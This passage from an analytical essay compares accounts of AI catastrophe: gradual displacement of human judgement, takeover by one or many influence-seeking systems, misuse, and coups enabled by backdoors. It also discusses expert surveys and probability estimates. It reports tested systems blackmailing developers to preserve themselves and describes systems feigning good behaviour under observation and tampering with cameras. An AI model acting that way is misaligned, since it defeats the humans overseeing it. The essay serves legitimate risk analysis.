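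Christiano had used a similar picture of nominal power to describe misalignment to Filan. He imagined a rich person whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything, and who can never find out whom to hold responsible. Kulveit thinks people could end up like this even if the systems are aligned, because the systems would serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. If the US government's AI obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. If it obeyed the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed.

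Davidson asked why those officials would not see this coming and change the system's goals. One possible reason is that they would accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do anything afterwards, as Kulveit's co-author imagines some leaders doing. Leaders who refuse this trade fall behind those who accept it, so they come under pressure to accept it too.

Davidson also acknowledges that companies might know how to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Nobody would then hear the warnings his objection depends on. One of OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT shows that training on users' approval can make a system more flattering, although the company soon withdrew the update. Davidson still thinks the danger is fairly small, because companies could use truthful systems internally and their employees would want them.

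### Owning wealth and being able to keep it

Another participant in the exchange with Davidson pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) makes a more general case of this kind. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. He argues that economic reasoning measures efficiency well but tends to leave out autonomy, because power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Free trade, for example, brought the United States economic benefits but left most of its military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. He names Christiano and Shulman among those who often use economic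 reasoning to forecast the future of AI.

Ngo's criticism applies to the premise about spending later. The owner who retains 69% of her share of the economy can keep it only while the people or systems that run the courts and the police uphold her claim. She may not lose it, but calculations about saving rates cannot establish whether she will.

One reply to Ngo objected that economists can explain credible threats and promises with repeated games, like the yearly dealings between the 100 banks. Ngo acknowledges that forecasters who think in economic terms correctly predicted the spread of AI and the enormous investment in it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Ngo's, arguing that people concerned with the far future sometimes make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that these tools tend to make bad futures look less likely.

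### Everyone, or everyone except a few owners

Suppose that AI companies produce nearly all the income in a country of 10 million people, and that 1,000 people own them. If the systems obey their owners, humans still direct the economy, but only those 1,000 do, and the other 99.99% of the country has lost control of it.

Better intent alignment makes it less likely that everyone loses control, but it could help a few owners take control from everyone else. For example, a bank's directors with a fully obedient system would no longer need to rely on loan officers, who might refuse to push expensive loans on pensioners.

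Davidson agrees that power could concentrate in this way without anyone staging a coup, as owners let markets run and states come to need their citizens less. Existing investment rules could contribute. In the 2025 exchange, the participant who raised the pensioner's position noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson answered that such rules would favour people who could invest over everyone else, and gave no reason to expect AI systems to gain at the expense of people in general.

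An agreement between the 100 banks would protect their owners' control, but it might do nothing for someone who owned no shares. Davidson suggests the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not depend on a new government payment each year, though they would still need the state to protect their property. The legislature would also have to pass the law while it still had reason to listen to people who owned nothing.

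## How the argument differs from other accounts of AI catastrophe

People could also lose control of their future more dramatically. One AI system, or many acting together, might seize power. Somebody might use AI to kill many people or overthrow a government. Each of these accounts requires different things to go wrong, so a good objection to one may not apply to another.

### One system takes over

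In the best-known account, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes control before anyone can stop it. As Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, this account usually rests on the claims that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips bears people no hostility but kills them so that they cannot switch it off.

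In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems in tests have hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves, but judge that the systems were too weak to succeed. This matters a lot for the takeover account but little for the displacement argument, because a bank's lending system could displace its officers' judgement without ever resisting an attempt to switch it off.

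### Many systems take over

The argument in the second part of *What failure looks like* does not depend on a single dominant system or a jump in ability. Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might seek influence for themselves, and they would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more responsibility. A lending system of this kind might lend sensibly for years while the bank trusted it with larger and larger loans.

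Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target, which suggests such systems could be common. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

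Once AI systems that seek influence exist, they are hard to remove. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, the best way for a system to gain power is to seem nice. Overseers can catch influence-seeking systems only while the overseers understand something the systems do not. After that, the overseers need automated help, and the helpers may also be seeking influence.

At first, failures would be isolated, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People who dealt promptly with every small failure might never see a medium-sized one that could have persuaded them to take more drastic action. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the systems would have more to gain from a catastrophe than from good behaviour. Christiano expected the breakdown to come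 during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

Ngo questioned this last stage in the comments on *What failure looks like*, arguing that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so might police each other. The world's leaders could likewise cause chaos by all launching coups at once, Ngo noted, but that does not make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong coordination. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because it did not specify what the systems would be doing or which shocks people could recover from. This complaint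 is fair, because the account does much more to explain why influence-seeking systems might survive training than how they would win.

### People who use AI against other people

In accounts of misuse, the harmful aim belongs to a person. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the system may follow its instructions accurately and do very little on its own. For example, someone trying to make a more infectious virus might need only advice. Intent alignment does not protect against this, and limiting the system's independence helps little. Restricting who can use the dangerous abilities would help more.

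An AI-assisted coup also starts with people, but these people want to rule the country. Amadori and colleagues call it a "snap coup" when whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides the existing political and military authorities. An engineer or a hacker could prepare for one by inserting a backdoor, a hidden way to control the system.

A coup might need much less capable AI if the state had already automated its army and civil service, because no soldiers or officials would be left to refuse orders. The plotters would only need to be able to command the machines. A government that gradually replaced its staff with AI for ordinary reasons could therefore make a later coup easier.

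| Account | Whose aim is harmful? | Does it need a jump in AI's ability? | Is there a decisive moment? | Early evidence | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | The system's | Usually | Yes | Systems that resist shutdown, or a sharp speed-up in AI research | Solving alignment before building such a system |
| Takeover by many systems | The systems' | No | Usually, during a crisis | Good behaviour only under observation, or small thefts and refusals | Better tests of motives, and less reliance on automation |
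| Misuse | A person's or group's | No, but it makes attacks worse | Usually the attack | Dangerous abilities in tests, or failed attacks | Restricting access and strengthening defences |
| AI-assisted coup | A few people's | Less so where force is already automated | Yes | Backdoors, or armed machines that answer to very few people | Independent inspection and divided command |
| Displacement of judgement | Nobody's, necessarily | No | No | Approvals that never change a decision, or staff who can no longer do the work | Keeping skills, alternatives and ways to challenge decisions |

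Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities or hidden aims before they release it. A model could pass all these tests and still displace people's judgement, because that depends on how banks and governments use it after release.

### Speed, number and alignment

Three variables distinguish most takeover stories. The first is speed, meaning whether AI's abilities suddenly jump far ahead of the earlier trend. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, meaning what undesirable goals the systems have and how they came to have them.

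A bank's lending system could end up with a bad goal in two ways. The bank might train it to maximise repayment within three years, and the system might pursue exactly that at the town's expense. Researchers call this outer misalignment, because the fault lies in the goal the bank chose for training. The system might instead learn to seek a larger share of the bank's business, because doing so went along with good scores during training. This is inner misalignment, and it is the main problem in the second part of *What failure looks like*.

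In the paperclip story, a single system causes a catastrophe quickly. Critch's Flash Economy and Production Web both involve many systems, but the first is fast and the second is slow. A slow catastrophe can also have a single winner, if one system buys more computing power than its rivals and keeps improving itself until they cannot resist it.

The variables also affect how long people have to intervene. A system that seeks only influence can act as soon as people can no longer take back control. That may be much earlier than in Christiano's 2021 story, where the systems must first control the cameras.

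In all these stories, the systems have bad goals, so the variables don't cover a coup carried out with obedient machines, or a society that loses its influence to systems that do what their owners want. The variables also don't capture how much a society depends on its systems. "Slow, many systems, misaligned" could describe a country that could safely switch its systems off tomorrow or one whose people would starve if it did.

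Amadori and colleagues sort experts' expectations into three doctrines. In the "dominance" doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligent AI controls it and can overpower everyone else. In the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of superintelligent AI and die out or permanently lose power. In the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work without overturning the economy or world politics. The displacement argument spans two of these doctrines, because it can begin with decades that look just like replacement and end with the permanent loss of power that Amadori and colleagues include under extinction.

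### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes two paths to catastrophe. On the decisive path, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

She identifies three differences between the paths. On one, the disturbance comes from a single system, reaches nearly everything at once, and accelerates straight to catastrophe. On the other, it comes from many systems, spreads through particular groups of institutions, and builds up as separate harms make each other worse.

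Her example of the accumulative path is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and few people trust their governments. A cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and countries too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

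Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

Kasirzadeh recommends different policies for the two paths. She proposes central control of advanced AI for the decisive path, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative path, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole financial system.

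Displacement of judgement resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative path but need not end in collapse. The power could stay on and banks could lend efficiently for centuries while nobody could change the purposes they served. A regulator watching for breakdown would find none. Christiano's scenario of many influence-seeking systems also fits that path only in part, because the systems build up slowly but then take power deliberately.

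### Whether people could stay partly in control

Reliance on automation connects the slow accounts to the sudden ones. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a chain of automation failures without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. For example, a bank that has lost its loan officers will be in trouble if other systems fail and it has to lend by hand, even if its own lending system is harmless.

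In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman argued that the essay misled readers about where a slow loss of control would end. The news site Vox had read the essay's first part as describing a future in which people survive but become irrelevant. Shulman thought systems with bad goals would eventually control the armed forces, after which people could not take anything back even if united.

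Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he had in mind. But he expected people to lose before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. If the only problem was choosing the right goals, he did not expect killer robots in the short term, because developers could train systems to act in ways that look acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong.

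Shulman reminded Christiano that he had written elsewhere about systems tampering with the cameras. Christiano replied that most plans for tampering would involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so this defence would fail only quite late. He accepted that a robot takeover would follow soon after that, perhaps in about a year.

Shulman thought that "intermediate scenarios are unstable". If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they have lost the power to undo things, they will go on to lose nearly all control. He did allow that the outcome could differ between countries, with AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's remain under human control.

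One commenter objected that fairly well-aligned systems might pursue the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment, so people would need to be able to check their work. Shulman's argument also assumes that whoever can fix things wants to, which may not be true of a few owners with obedient AI. His argument is strongest when everyone, including the owners, is losing control to the machines.

If Shulman is right, people would be rich without influence only briefly before something worse happened. That would change what people should fear, but it would have less effect on when they should act. Christiano thought the last real chance to prevent disaster would come before any robot army existed, even if that period looked short to an observer.

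### A break caused by people

Jedlička also doubts that a gradual loss would stay gradual, but he expects people to interrupt it. His August 2026 paper criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

The change starts with how people interpret AI. Those interpretations become historically important when groups organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies, opposed by people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. A social singularity occurs when such responses become powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. Predictions of superhuman AI could then turn out wrong because they led people to prevent it.

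He also expects different outcomes in different places. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. People might therefore lose influence completely in one country but only partly in another, although competition between countries could gradually reduce the difference.

Despite the paper's title, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička treats the break as likely rather than necessary. He can imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before a seemingly sudden revolt. His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These examples are good evidence that people resist, but not that resistance works, since Jedlička himself says that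 its direct impact was often short-lived. He adds that a government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger. Resistance probably also has to come early, because a strike by loan officers achieves nothing once the bank can lend without them.

### What researchers considered likely

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and to divide the probability among possible causes. The questions went out in August 2020, and 75 researchers replied.

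| Scenario | Average probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligent system | 16% |
| Many influence-seeking systems (second part of Christiano's essay) | 16% |
| Pursuit of measurable goals (first part of his essay) | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The median answers were also close together, between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, with war and misuse counted separately. Individual researchers held strong, conflicting opinions that roughly cancelled out, so the similar medians do not show a consensus that all five were equally likely. The measurable-goals scenario is the closest to displacement of judgement, but its small lead means little. AI-assisted coups were not a separate option.

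The sample also leaned towards people who worried about AI, because the respondents had devoted their careers to its dangers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that results only a few years old may no longer be valid, because ChatGPT's release significantly changed how participants saw AI's progress.

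A newer and much larger survey is less useful for comparing the accounts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, thousands of AI researchers answered differently worded questions in 2023 about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for most wordings and 10% for one. The questions were about how bad the outcome would be, so the answers can't be used to update the 2020 figures on how it would happen. Tim van Erven, a participant quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to find out whether most AI researchers were concerned.

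### How to estimate a chain of steps

Sienicki and Sienicki propose breaking such estimates into parts. For a sudden catastrophe caused by a misaligned system, they list the barriers that would have to fail: alignment, evaluation before release, containment, governance, and intervention once things go wrong. Even then, people might recover. A gradual loss of power has different steps: important authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and finally they lose every realistic way of regaining it.

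Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and *E* a permanent existential outcome. Let *Q* be the probability of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The last term includes gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from it implicitly assumes this term is zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates, so all the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose each of the five barriers fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together only 0.03% of the time. But barriers often rely on the same staff, data or AI models. If each later barrier fails 60% of the time once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all five fail is:

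20% × 60% × 60% × 60% × 60% = 2.6%

This is about 80 times higher. For the same reason, an officer who reviews a loan using only the system's own summary is a weak second barrier.

If people avoid a permanent outcome after 90% of catastrophes, the sudden path contributes about 0.26%. For the gradual path, suppose there is a 50% chance that authority passes to machines, a 30% chance that people then lose meaningful influence, and a 20% chance that they then lose every way back. Multiplied together, these give 3%. If that is the chance whenever no catastrophe happens, the total is:

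2.6% × 10% + 97.4% × 3% = 3.2%

With these numbers, halving the chance of a sudden catastrophe would reduce the total only to about 3.1%. But if the chance of losing every way to recover were 1% instead of 20%, the sudden path would contribute more to the total than the gradual one. The comparison depends heavily on this chance, which nobody knows how to measure.

Estimates of recovery can mislead too. If two of ten possible catastrophes would be permanent, *Q*, the share that are recoverable, is 80%. Suppose a new safeguard prevents six of the recoverable ones and one of the permanent ones. *Q* falls to 67%, because two of the remaining three are recoverable, even though the safeguard has halved the number of permanent catastrophes.

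Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because a society that has gone 50 years without regaining control of its institutions might still regain it in the 51st. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend saying only that a society has not recovered by a certain date. To call the loss permanent, an author would also have to explain what had ruled out every realistic way to recover.
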